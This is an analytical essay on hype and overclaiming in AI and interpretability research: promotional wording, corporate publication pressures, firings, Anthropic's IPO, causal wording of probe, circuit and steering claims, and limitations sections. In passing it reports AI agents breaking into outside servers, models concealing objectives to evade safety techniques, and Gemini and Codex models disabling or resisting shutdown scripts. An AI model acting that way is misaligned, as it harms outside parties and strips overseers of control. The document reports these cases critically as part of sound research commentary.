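Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026), in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, measured how often the abstracts of 24,772 NeurIPS papers used promotional words, which stress qualities such as importance, novelty, rigour and scale. The rate rose by about half, from 1.10 per 100 words in 2015 to 1.69 in 2024, or roughly one extra promotional word in a 150-word abstract. It rose more slowly in preprints from fields outside machine learning.

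In *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*, Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth (2025) counted 139 promotional terms in the abstracts of 17 million journal articles published between 2000 and 2024. Relative to the length of the abstract, the terms became more frequent in all 23 fields they examined. Business used the most promotional language for most of the period, but computer science now ranks first. They suggest that authors may be exaggerating to compete for reviewers' limited attention, though they did not test this.

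Both teams think AI writing tools have contributed to the rise in promotional language. Rangarajan and Krishnan found that the gap between machine learning and other fields widened faster after late 2022, when these tools became widely available. Cunningham and colleagues scored abstracts by how often they contained 300 words that AI-generated abstracts overuse, such as "delve". In each of the four fields they compared, the quarter of recent papers with the highest scores had about 30% more promotional language than the quarter with the lowest. Part of this difference may come from the method, because "groundbreaking" is typical of both AI writing and hype. Authors who like promotional prose may also be more likely to use AI tools. Still, if the tools do add praise by default, some promotional framing gets into papers without anyone choosing it.

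A more basic weakness of the counts is that many of the words counted also have neutral uses. Both studies draw on a list that Neil Millar and colleagues compiled from biomedical grant applications. In AI research, a "robust" model is one that keeps working when its inputs change, and an "efficient" one needs less computing power, so more papers on these subjects would raise the count even if nobody boasted. Cunningham and colleagues got very similar results from other lists of terms, which is somewhat reassuring, but any list has this problem.

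Millar later helped to measure hype in *Hype or not?* (Batalo, Shimomoto and Millar, 2025). Three annotators judged 550 sentences from successful grant applications, 50 for each of eleven adjectives that can stress novelty. One of their main tests was whether the sentence would lose any meaning without the adjective.

| Adjective | Uses judged promotional |
|---|---|
| first | 34% |
| novel | 36% |
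| emerging | 48% |
| latest | 59% |
| creative, unique | 68% |
| innovative | 82% |
| groundbreaking, revolutionary, unparalleled, unprecedented | 100% |

The last row partly reflects the instructions, which told annotators to treat those four words as hype in nearly every case. The annotators initially disagreed about 119 of the 550 sentences and, after discussion, discarded 13 they could not settle. Most uses of "novel" in this sample were not hype.

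Even a perfect count of promotional words could not show that a claim is false, because such words are sometimes accurate. Batalo and colleagues point out that penicillin really was revolutionary. A paper can also overclaim without using any of the counted words. Batalo and colleagues distinguish hype, which concerns value, from exaggerated certainty, as when "might cause" becomes "causes". A count of adjectives would also miss the change from "suggest" to "revealed" in Anthropic's post about natural language autoencoders.

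These studies also don't show that promotion works. Their samples include only accepted NeurIPS papers, published journal articles and, in Millar's collection, funded applications. To find out whether promotional language helps, researchers would have to compare these with rejected papers and applications. Rangarajan and Krishnan compared the most-cited tenth of NeurIPS papers with the least-cited tenth, but on readability rather than promotional language. The most-cited papers were slightly easier to read, scoring 20.8 against 18.7 on a scale that runs to 100. Neither study of abstracts separated AI safety papers from the rest or looked at company blog posts, where authors have more freedom in their wording.

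### Failures, funding and jobs

Authors can also make a method look better by leaving out what failed. Lipton and Steinhardt ask reviewers to imagine two papers that report the same improvement. One describes a simple idea that works and two that don't, while the other presents all three as a package. The first contains more information and deserves more credit, but a reviewer who values novelty may prefer the second. Authors also make a method look better when they pick their clearest examples, as Templeton and colleagues did for their first four features.

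Grants give researchers another reason to promote their work. Batalo and colleagues cite earlier studies to support the view that promotional and confident language can bias how readers evaluate research. For people who want to start a company, publicity can lead to money more directly. Lipton, who has worked with investors, says they are sometimes drawn to start-ups whose research has received press coverage, and Lipton and Steinhardt add that investors sometimes fund a start-up on the basis of a single paper. They say they cannot tell whether exaggerated language attracted the investors or the investors encouraged the language. Journalists also like comparisons with people. One article from the period described an autoencoder as a "simulated brain", much as headlines in 2026 described Anthropic's "J-space" as Claude's hidden mind.

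A reputation for safety also helps a company hire. A commentary in The State of AI mentions a researcher, Coxon, who joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. Coxon described the safety work there as sincere but hard to protect when competitors are advancing. This is only one person's account, but it shows how safety research can be worth money to a company even when it does not improve a product.

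### What companies allow their researchers to publish

A company can make the published record look more positive by delaying or withholding unfavourable papers. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review and introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Current and former staff told the newspaper that the company was especially reluctant to release work that would help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rival models. DeepMind replied that its teams could still publish and contribute to wider research. Keeping inventions from competitors is ordinary business and does not distort what the public knows about safety, but holding back unflattering comparisons would. The evidence that DeepMind has held back such comparisons comes mainly from unnamed sources.

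In December 2025 Wired described a similar dispute at OpenAI, over research on AI's effects on the economy. Its sources said the company had become more guarded about publishing negative findings. One economist had left after telling colleagues that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's de facto advocacy arm. OpenAI said that it had expanded the scope of its economic research. The economist's departure and message to colleagues support the claim that some staff felt this pressure, but do not show that the company altered a result.

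Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) write in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that companies increasingly keep findings internal and tie research teams closely to product teams. They add that commercial incentives may stop companies from publicising results that could hurt sales or invite regulation. Around a product launch, for instance, a study of a model's faults gives customers a reason to wait.

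Strauss and colleagues' own data give this argument only modest support. They examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five AI companies and six American universities. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes problems of models in use, such as misinformation or medical advice, compared with 6% of the papers from universities, which had no chatbot to protect. They note that outside researchers lack data on how people use these products, which may explain the universities' low figure. But the companies' low figure is not, by itself, evidence of suppression.

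Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability work than any of the six universities. If company controls keep unwelcome findings at these three from being published, the most widely read part of the literature will lean towards good news, even if every published paper is accurate.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Rules about what employees may share also affect research. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) includes both sides' accounts. The company said that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details.

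The researchers disagree. Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit evaluator. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. Korbak replied that "talking to METR" was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three researchers wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material with other companies. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

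Nobody disputes that OpenAI dismissed the three or that it objected to how they handled information. Its motive is disputed, and an outsider who has not seen the messages has little basis for choosing between the accounts. The effect on other staff may not depend on the motive. The three said they feared that the company's statements about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. A researcher who is unsure what is allowed has a reason to leave an awkward finding out of a draft, or not to discuss it with an evaluator. That would be hard to detect from outside, and the letter does not identify a paper that anyone changed.

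### Investors

Anthropic, whose papers have been at the centre of several disputes over framing, filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading publicly on 19 November. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, reported that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day. So a researcher there who writes about whether people can understand or control Claude may own stock whose price depends partly on the answer.

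The financial link is closest for the founders. A photograph in Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) shows Chris Olah at the opening bell. Olah, a co-founder who leads the company's interpretability research, co-wrote the 2024 paper that Casper criticised. These ties are documented, but no evidence shows that they have affected any paper's wording, and the 2024 dispute began more than two years before the listing.

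Before the offering, SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* predicted that if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot, analysts might call Anthropic slow and too safe, and investors might punish the company even if it had made the right decision. A company in that position would want its safety research to sound like progress, preferably progress that does not delay products.

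Anthropic has some protection against this. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must by law balance its stockholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI and the interests of people it affects. The seven founders together control 50.1% of the vote on most matters put to stockholders, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. Outside stockholders therefore cannot easily replace management, though they can still sell their shares.

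The prospectus itself contains many caveats. Its risk section takes up about 94 of roughly 300 pages (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*) and runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Anthropic tells investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result".

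Nolan thought these might be the wildest risk disclosures from any company going public. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, instead complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, treats most alignment problems as ordinary ones and plays down the danger "quite a lot". Both reactions are reasonable, because the warnings are extreme for Wall Street but mild compared with the 10% to 25% chance that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given of AI destroying humanity. Mowshowitz also thinks the company wants to sound as much like a normal one as possible, which would explain the tone but is a guess about motive.

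### Laws and lawmakers

Companies that lobby for laws have a further reason to present their safety record favourably. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints against Anthropic made in October 2026 by Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies on behalf of the safety movement. One complaint is about a letter to Congress on incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. The company blamed a misconfiguration and said that the incidents did not point to "misaligned goals", but later walked the statement back. Another is about a draft bill, shared with Congress, that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law.

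Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled both matters better. He defended its overall record by listing steps that had cost the company money, including supporting a California safety law when regulation was unpopular, adopting strict safeguards against biological misuse, and delaying the Mythos model. He noted that critics could suggest an ulterior motive for each of these too. Mowshowitz does not think the steps were schemes, but suspects that other considerations forced the company to take several of them.

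The letter is the clearest example here of promotional framing to lawmakers, because Anthropic chose the more comforting explanation of a safety failure and then retreated from it. This does not prove that anyone meant to mislead, since people who work on a model every day may sincerely find the comforting explanation more convincing.

### Pressures towards candour

The law sometimes pushes companies to be more careful. Anthropic's first announcement that it had submitted a draft prospectus, in June 2026, was two short paragraphs that did not praise its technology. Anthropic published it under Rule 135, a securities rule for such notices. No similar rule governs the form of a post about interpretability. The commentary in The State of AI argues that warnings about existential risk had done Anthropic little harm for years and had even helped its brand, whereas a company is legally liable for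 the warnings in its prospectus. This liability encourages companies to be thorough, but it does little to make particular risks stand out, because few investors will read 69,800 words of risks.

Consumer law covers a wider range of statements. The US Federal Trade Commission, which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the agency was seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The inquiry gives both companies a reason to check that what they say about safety matches their internal records, though it is not a finding that either misled anyone.

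Legal risk can also make companies more secretive. Strauss and colleagues warn that companies may face liability for disclosing data about how AI systems behave in use, and recommend legal protection for sharing it with outside researchers. Without such protection, a cautious lawyer might remove an exaggerated claim but also advise against publishing the study that disproved it.

Outside evaluators can reduce this problem because they write their own reports. METR published a detailed account of the Hugging Face incident in late August 2026, about a month after OpenAI disclosed it. According to Mowshowitz, METR has also questioned the methodology of an Anthropic risk report while agreeing that the risk was low. Such criticism is valuable because a company has little incentive to find fault with an argument whose conclusion it likes. Evaluators still depend on companies for access and on employees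 to speak frankly, which is partly why the dismissals at OpenAI worried people outside the company.

Researchers also care what their colleagues think. An exaggerated claim invites others to test it, and they may find that a simple baseline does just as well. Lipton and Steinhardt agree that science corrects itself, but they add that it does so through recurring arguments about standards. Such arguments can take a long time to have an effect. Kantamneni and colleagues published their comparison of SAE probes with simpler methods about nine months after *Scaling Monosemanticity*, long after journalists and bloggers had reported the original claims.

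## Matching the wording of a claim to the evidence

An author with no wish to impress anyone can still overclaim by picking the wrong verb. "A classifier can predict refusal from this layer's activity" and "this layer computes refusal" might both describe one experiment with a probe, but the experiment supports only the sentence about the classifier. Authors can catch such errors by taking each main claim through five steps:

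1. Name the method and the quantity it measured.
2. Say what that method can establish.
3. Choose a verb no stronger than that.
4. State the tested range, including the models, layers and prompts.
5. Say what further evidence would justify the stronger sentence.

Most of these steps come from a checklist in *Position* by Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), who argue that interpretability researchers should state their claims in the language of causal inference, the field that distinguishes causes from correlations. In a separate paper, also titled *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) go further by asking for a numbered section that lists the assumptions behind each causal claim and explains how the conclusions would change if those assumptions failed.

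### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Joshi and colleagues sort claims using Judea Pearl's causal ladder, whose three rungs are association, intervention and counterfactuals. Evidence from one rung does not by itself support a claim on a higher one. Their running example is refusal, when a model declines a request.

Suppose researchers record a model's internal state h at one layer while it reads many prompts. For each prompt they note whether the model refuses (y = 1) or complies (y = 0). They have found an association if

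p(y | h) ≠ p(y)

which means that knowing h changes the probability of refusal. They can then write that refusal is decodable from this layer. They cannot write that the model represents refusal there, or that the layer computes it. An earlier layer might detect violent language, for example, and affect both h and the refusal, in which case h would predict refusal without causing it.

To learn whether h affects refusal, the researchers have to change it. They replace h with a chosen value h̃, let the rest of the network run as usual, and compare

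p(y | do(h := h̃)) with p(y)

The "do" marks a value that the researchers set rather than observed. If the refusal rate changes, they can write that intervening at this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions. They still cannot call the layer "the refusal mechanism" or promise that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

A counterfactual claim concerns a single case. Someone has jailbroken the model with the prompt x₀, and the researchers look for a value h̃ that would have made it refuse:

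y[h ← h̃](x₀) = 1

If researchers find a change that would have caused refusal on a particular run, they can report that effect for that run. They cannot extend the claim to other prompts without a model of how the parts of the system interact.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable at present, because testing one requires holding fixed everything else that shaped the original run. This seems too strict for a single run of a neural network. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) explains that a network contains no extra randomness, so a fixed input and a fixed intervention always give the same activations and output. A researcher can therefore run the jailbroken prompt again with h̃ in place and observe the output. Joshi and colleagues themselves say it is an open question when activation patching and counterfactual reasoning give the same answer.

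Calling something "the refusal mechanism" is harder to justify for a different reason. It implies that nothing else in the network does the same job. Joshi and colleagues call this issue identifiability, meaning whether the evidence rules out rival explanations. In an appendix they say that going from "a circuit" to "the circuit" is not a mismatch between rungs, but they count it as one when they rate papers. The abstract on the conference page for *Position* also gives "counterfactuals" another meaning, predictions of behaviour on unseen examples. Asking what else could have produced the result may therefore help an author more than asking which rung a sentence is on.

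### Choosing a verb

Joshi and colleagues drew up a list of common methods and phrases for their raters. The table gives the main ones.

| Evidence | Typical methods | Wording it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Linear probes; finding which texts activate an SAE feature; attention maps | "correlates with", "predicts", "is decodable from", "activates on" |
| Intervention | Activation patching; ablation, which removes a component; steering | "causally affects", "mediates", "is sufficient for" |
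| Counterfactual | Tests of whether a component is necessary, or whether a proposed mechanism fully explains a behaviour; proofs of uniqueness | "encodes", "represents", "computes", "stores", "controls", "the circuit" |

Even their own paper is inconsistent about where "encodes" belongs. The list for raters puts it with the counterfactual claims, but the checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of association. An author who followed the checklist could use the word for a probe result, and a rater would mark the sentence as two rungs too strong. Writing "Y is decodable from X" avoids the problem.

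Joshi and colleagues also praise the wording of two papers. Chaudhary and Geiger tested SAEs against a baseline and wrote that SAEs "struggle to reach" it. Kramár and colleagues wrote that probes for monitoring a commercial model "fail to generalise". Both statements describe how a tool performed and make no claim about what the model does internally, so test results alone can support them.

### Rewriting claims about probes and features

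In an invented example from Joshi and colleagues, a team trains a linear probe on a model's twelfth layer, and the probe tells positive from negative texts with 92% accuracy. The team might write that "the model encodes sentiment at layer 12," but the probe's success does not show that the model uses the information.

Research on BERT, an older language model, shows that a probe's accuracy is limited evidence of what a model represents or uses. A probe identified parts of speech from BERT's activations with more than 97% accuracy, and people often took this to mean that BERT represents parts of speech. But similar probes also did well at predicting labels that researchers had assigned at random. Another team found that a probe's accuracy in predicting a property did not indicate how much BERT relied on that property.

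A better sentence about sentiment would be: "A linear probe predicts sentiment from layer-12 activations with 92% accuracy on new texts; we did not test whether the model uses this information." To justify a stronger claim, the team would have to alter the part of the activations the probe reads and show that the model's output changes accordingly.

"Feature 4123 represents deception" has similar problems. The evidence is usually a set of passages that activate the SAE feature, plus a description that predicts when it will activate on new text. Joshi and colleagues cite a study in which such descriptions scored well even for networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. The label also depends on the passages chosen. If the honest passages in a sample happen to be more formal than the deceptive ones, a feature for informality could be mislabeled as a deception feature.

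The feature may also depend on the SAE. Leask and colleagues, cited by Lin and Liu, trained SAEs of different sizes on the same model and found that about a third of the features in a larger one were missing from a smaller one. A safer claim is therefore "In this SAE, feature 4123 activates more strongly on our deceptive passages than on honest passages in a similar style." If the team then turns the feature up and the model deceives more often, it can report that too, with the prompts it used. The team would need to test several sets of passages and several SAEs before calling 4123 "a deception feature" without qualification, and it would need even more evidence to call it "the deception feature".

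### Rewriting claims about circuits

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) starts from a demonstration by the company Goodfire, in which the model Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". When Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba" and its probability for "Scar" was 0.24, compared with 0.91 after the removal of 18 random neurons. This evidence does not support calling the 18 neurons "the model's Lion King circuit", because it does not show whether all 18 were necessary or whether removing other neurons could have had the same effect.

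Yavuz investigated these questions in three smaller models with groups of 12 neurons, few enough to test all 4,096 possible subsets. Each question had two steps, such as working out that the main character of *The Lion King* is Simba and then naming Simba's enemy. Yavuz ran the model on the question for the first step alone, copied the activity of the 12 neurons, and patched it into the run on the full question. In most cases, the model then gave the intermediate answer, such as "Simba". Patching 12 random neurons never had this effect.

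The full group of neurons was rarely needed to change the answer. For the Lion King question, four of the 12 neurons were enough in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. Often two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. Yavuz found such pairs for 3 of 10 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B.

Yavuz's experiment on capital cities gives a further reason for caution. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the correct capital by 27%, while zeroing random neurons made almost no difference. But the answers hardly changed when Yavuz gave the selected neurons the values they had taken on other questions. These values were nearly the same whatever the question, so the model seems to need the neurons for something more general than knowledge of capitals. A team that had run only the first test might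 have announced that it had found the neurons for that knowledge.

A sentence that fits the evidence on the Lion King question would be "In Qwen3-1.7B, patching these 12 neurons changes the answer from 'Scar' to 'Simba', and four of them are enough; we tested combinations only within this group." Yavuz is similarly careful, stating that the study does not recover the full connectivity of circuits and does not refute Goodfire's result, because it did not test Goodfire's 18 neurons.

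Even "a circuit" can depend heavily on how researchers look for it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that in small networks, several circuits could reproduce a behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) looked for the circuit that GPT-2 small, an early language model, uses to work out which person in a sentence receives something. Mahale varied seven choices that analysts must make, using only options from published software. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement, like one a company might file under the EU's AI Act, giving the circuit's size and most important layers.

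Two sets of choices led to different statements 73.2% of the time. About 48% of the statements credited the early layers and 44% the late ones. Some of these differences arose because the choices produced circuits of different sizes, but even among circuits of equal size, 27.1% of pairs led to different statements about which layers mattered. The results are also harder to interpret because more than half of the combinations produced no circuit, and over half of the rest used the same evaluation metric, out of four.

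In an early section headed "What this paper is not claiming", Mahale rejects several conclusions readers might draw, including that the circuits are no better than random, and limits the results to one model and one task. The subtitle, "Circuit-Level Interpretability Evidence Does Not Survive Defensible Analytic Variation", omits that limit. By the five steps above, it should end with "in GPT-2 small".

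The same care applies to negative results. If a team removes a component and nothing changes, the model may still normally use that component, because another part of the network may take over when it is gone. Writing that the model does not use the component would then understate its role. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) discusses causes that an intervention fails to reveal. "Removing this head alone did not change the answer" is accurate whether or not the network has a backup.

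### Rewriting claims about steering

Suppose that adding a vector to a model's activations makes it write more formally. "The model represents formality along this direction" goes too far, because many other vectors could have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a short argument for this. For weak steering, the model's scores for each possible next word are roughly

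o ≈ o₀ + αJv

where o₀ is the scores without steering, v is the vector, α is its strength and J describes how small changes at that layer affect the scores. If J turns some other vector w into zero, then

J(v + w) = Jv + Jw = Jv

so v + w steers the model just as v does. Where one such w exists, so do infinitely many, since any multiple of w will also do.

Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiments offer some support. They compared vectors obtained by two methods, in two models and for five traits such as politeness and truthfulness. In one case the vectors pointed in broadly opposite directions, but a classifier found little difference between the texts they produced. Such a match is informative only if both vectors had a real effect, since two vectors with no effect would also match. Venkatesh and Kurapath treated differences up to 0.2 as negligible, but when they added 50 random directions to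 each vector, the average difference exceeded 0.2 in three of ten cases. They still concluded that the vectors were equivalent, though "mostly similar in effect" would have fit these results better.

A well-known example is the 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. "Mediated" is a reasonable verb for the result of an intervention, but "a single direction" implies that there are no others. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability, and finds distinct directions for them. Steering along these directions has much the same effect, so the earlier result holds up fairly well as a way to control a model. "A refusal direction" would have fit both findings. Joshi and colleagues are also careless about the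 2024 paper. They cite it in a passage on "purely associational evidence" but later cite it for showing that steering can induce refusal, which is evidence from an intervention.

A steering vector can also contain concepts other than the one it is named for. When Anthropic subtracted an evaluation-awareness direction from Claude Sonnet 4.5, misbehaviour rose. A footnote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says the direction might also have contained concepts related to misbehaviour, so subtracting it could have caused the rise directly. Nanda and colleagues doubt that this happened but recommend checking for it.

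For the formality example, a team could write: "Adding this vector at layer 16 made the model's answers to 100 test prompts more formal, according to a classifier. Other vectors may do the same, and we do not know whether the model uses this direction when it writes formally on its own." To support a stronger claim, the team could show that the vector works on very different prompts and does not change other traits.

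### How often the wording goes too far

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study to estimate how common such mismatches are. They chose 50 interpretability papers from 2021 to 2026, and Claude Opus 4.5 picked out 186 claims from them. The model then placed each claim's method and wording on a three-rung ladder of association, intervention and counterfactual. A claim had a gap if its wording was on a higher rung than its method.

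Of the 185 claims the model could rate, 99 (53.5%) had a gap between wording and evidence. The wording was one rung too high in 76 of these and two rungs too high in the other 23. A typical one-rung gap was a patching result presented as "the circuit", and a typical two-rung gap was a probe result reported with "encodes". Circuit papers had the highest average gap rate (0.64), and papers on practical applications had the lowest (0.35), although there were only seven of them.

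The rates were almost identical in abstracts (53.3%) and elsewhere (52.9%), even though authors have little space for qualifications in an abstract. Joshi and colleagues take this as a sign of habit across the field, which is plausible, but two features of the study could have hidden a difference. The raters scored "may encode" as if it were "encodes", so they would have missed any extra hedging in the body of a paper. And when the team checked 43 claims against the original papers, 16% needed correcting, mostly because the model had recorded the wrong location.

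The overall figure is also uncertain. No human rated the full set of claims. Seven language models rated them all again and found gaps in between 34.4% and 65.6% of them. One of the seven was Claude Opus 4.5 again, now with a single fixed prompt instead of an interactive session with human oversight, and it found gaps in 41.9% of the claims. The seven models' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.66 for methods but only 0.56 for wording. Joshi and colleagues had decided in advance to count anything above 0.6 as substantial agreement. All the models had probably read interpretability papers in training, so they might make the same mistakes.

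Joshi and colleagues call it a robust conclusion that 47% to 54% of claims are worded more strongly than the method supports. The range reflects only whether the scoring counts claims whose gap rests solely on a conventional phrase, not the much larger disagreement between raters. By their own checklist, the result should read more like "Claude Opus 4.5 judged that 99 of 185 claims, from 50 papers we selected, could be read as stronger than their methods support; other models gave rates from 34% to 66%."

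They say that the number does not show that the findings are unreliable, and that nobody should cite it as evidence of that. For example, one paper in their sample claimed to have "fully" reverse-engineered an algorithm. Its methods did not support wording that strong, but several groups have replicated its findings.

Lin and Liu had 30 papers rated by two people, who found none with a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. However, the raters saw only titles, abstracts and basic details, where such a section could not have appeared. A smaller audit is more convincing on this point because its single rater looked through the papers' main text. That rater also found no such section in any of the ten papers. Depending on how the two raters' disagreements are settled, 19 to 26 of the 30 papers in the larger sample used a performance measure to support a causal claim without stating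 the assumptions that connect the two.

### Convention and practical success

Joshi and colleagues accept that people often use "encodes" to mean that a probe can find the information, and "the circuit" to mean the one described in the paper, without implying that it is the only one. Some researchers would consider these conventions harmless. When Joshi and colleagues stopped counting claims whose gap came only from such phrases, the rate fell from 53.5% to 47.0%, so on their ratings convention accounts for a small part of the total.

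The defence works best when every reader knows the convention. Authors can help by defining the word once: "By 'encodes' we mean that a linear probe can recover the information." But the definition will probably appear only in the body of the paper, and an official who reads in the title or abstract that a model "encodes deception" has no reason to suspect a technical meaning. The plainer phrase is therefore better in titles and abstracts, even if it is a few words longer.

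Another objection is that practical success matters more than causal vocabulary. Nanda and colleagues recommend that researchers judge their understanding by whether it helps with an objective task, which can be as simple as predicting the effect of an intervention and then testing the prediction. Joshi and colleagues answer that success on one task can mislead, because a method may work there for reasons that do not apply elsewhere. Their example is SAE probes that did badly on data unlike their training data.

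The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Nanda and colleagues also warn against trusting a test task too much, and their approach makes careful wording easier. For example, a team that wants to catch harmful requests can report how many its probe caught and on what data, without saying what the model "represents". Lin and Liu exempt papers that describe their results without causal language.

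Practical researchers still overclaim when they move from a successful test to an explanation. Nanda and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script while working through maths problems. They read the model's written reasoning, suspected that it could not reconcile finishing the problems with allowing the shutdown, and changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority. The model always complied after that, and they conclude that it "was simply confused".

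That may well be right, and the successful prediction is good evidence for it. But they observed only that a clearer instruction stopped the behaviour, which could also happen if the model understood the original instruction and gave it too little weight. The narrower description is also safer to apply to other models. As Nanda and colleagues note, the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

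## Writing limitations that inform the reader

A paper can use accurate verbs and still mislead if its most serious weakness appears only in the last paragraph, after less serious limitations such as the computing budget. Authors often know about such weaknesses and choose not to stress them. For *REAL ML* (2022), Smith, Amershi and colleagues asked machine learning researchers how they handle the limitations of their work, and designed a worksheet to help them handle limitations better.

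### What authors leave out, and why

The study involved 30 researchers in three stages. First, the team interviewed 20 machine learning researchers, who each searched one of their own papers for limitations as if it had not yet been published. Then it interviewed six people who knew the field but specialised in subjects such as psychology, social science or research ethics, and who might notice habits that insiders take for granted. Finally, four machine learning researchers used a near-final worksheet without help on papers they were preparing to submit, and answered a survey. The team revised the worksheet throughout.

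More than half of the participants raised the fear that admitting limitations would get a paper rejected. One disclosed only a few, even when aware of others, to avoid giving reviewers "fuel". Another usually stopped at three or four, partly for practical reasons and partly "to not admit to too many limitations for the reviewers". A third left out limitations with possible harms to society because other machine learning papers don't mention them. Several admitted playing down limits on how far their results generalise, since reviewers value general results.

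Some omissions have more innocent causes. Junior researchers found limitations hard to recognise, in part because few published papers discuss them, and advisers had told two participants that they listed too many. Page limits force authors to choose which limitations to include, and they don't know how to choose. One participant reported that researchers kept asking for a "Richter scale" of severity.

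The participants were mostly volunteers recruited through social media and personal contacts, so they were probably more willing than average to discuss limitations. This makes their reluctance more striking, but the sample can't show how common such reluctance is across the field. Smith and colleagues also did not test whether reviewers punish candour. According to the checklist wording in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024), NeurIPS tells reviewers not to, and warns authors that a reviewer may find an unacknowledged limitation anyway.

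The worksheet has five columns. Authors list their limitations in the first, the type of each (such as generalisability or robustness) in the second, and in the third its source, which may be a constraint outside their control, an unforeseen problem or a decision they made. In the fourth they write what they could have done instead, and in the fifth what people need to know, thinking separately about reviewers, other researchers, practitioners and those affected by systems built on the work. In one sample entry, a team paid crowd workers to label social media comments as toxic. The team could have asked the platform's users instead, and readers need to know that the findings apply only to the hired workers' idea of toxicity.

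Authors brainstorm about sources before they look at types, because participants who started with the list of types clung to its examples. The full exercise takes at least an hour and 45 minutes. All four survey respondents agreed that it left them better prepared to write about their limitations, but they were colleagues or collaborators of the team, and nobody compared their papers with papers written without it. The worksheet has no column for numbers or rank. Authors who are short of space are advised to favour the limitations with the biggest impact, but they have to judge which those are. An author could therefore complete every column and still put the decisive caveat where readers are likely to miss it.

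### What required sections changed

Smith and colleagues knew of no major machine learning venue that required a limitations section. Soon afterwards, two leading conferences on language technology, EMNLP and ACL, introduced the requirement, starting with EMNLP 2022. *What Limits Us?* (Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues, 2026) collected 16,067 limitations sections from EMNLP and ACL papers between 2020 and 2025 and used a language model to label each passage by topic. Fewer than 10% of papers had such a section before the rule, compared with 97.8% at EMNLP 2022 and 100% at EMNLP 2025.

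The content of these sections has improved less. The median section has stayed at around 140 to 150 words since the rule began. It was 191 words at ACL 2021, though authors who volunteered a section may have had more to say. The average number of types of limitation per section rose from 1.63 at ACL 2020 to 3.02 at EMNLP 2025, which leaves roughly 50 words for each. The most common type is now a limit on scope, such as having tested only certain models, which appeared in about 30% of sections in 2020 and more than 65% in 2025. Such statements are true of every study, and authors risk little by making them. Thaeprasit and colleagues warn against attributing this shift to the rule, because large language models spread through the field at the same time.

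Some of those 50 words don't describe limitations. Thaeprasit and colleagues found that 40.2% of the other kinds of remarks directly after a limitation were about future work, compared with 32.8% if the same passages were in random order. Of the other remarks directly before a limitation, 17.5% reported strong results, compared with 11.8% in random order. These differences are modest and do not reveal anyone's intentions, but they are consistent with a habit of softening bad news. In 90 papers from 2025, the section stated no limitations and contained only other material, such as plans for further research. *LimGen* (Faizullah, Urlana and Mishra, 2024), which examined 60 papers by hand, also found many that presented future plans as limitations. When a paper says only that "future work could cover other languages", readers have to infer that the present study covers just one.

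Papers whose authors all worked for large companies mentioned limits on scope less often than papers with no such authors (56.6% compared with 63.6%). The company authors may have been less candid, or they may have had fewer limits to report because they could afford to test more models.

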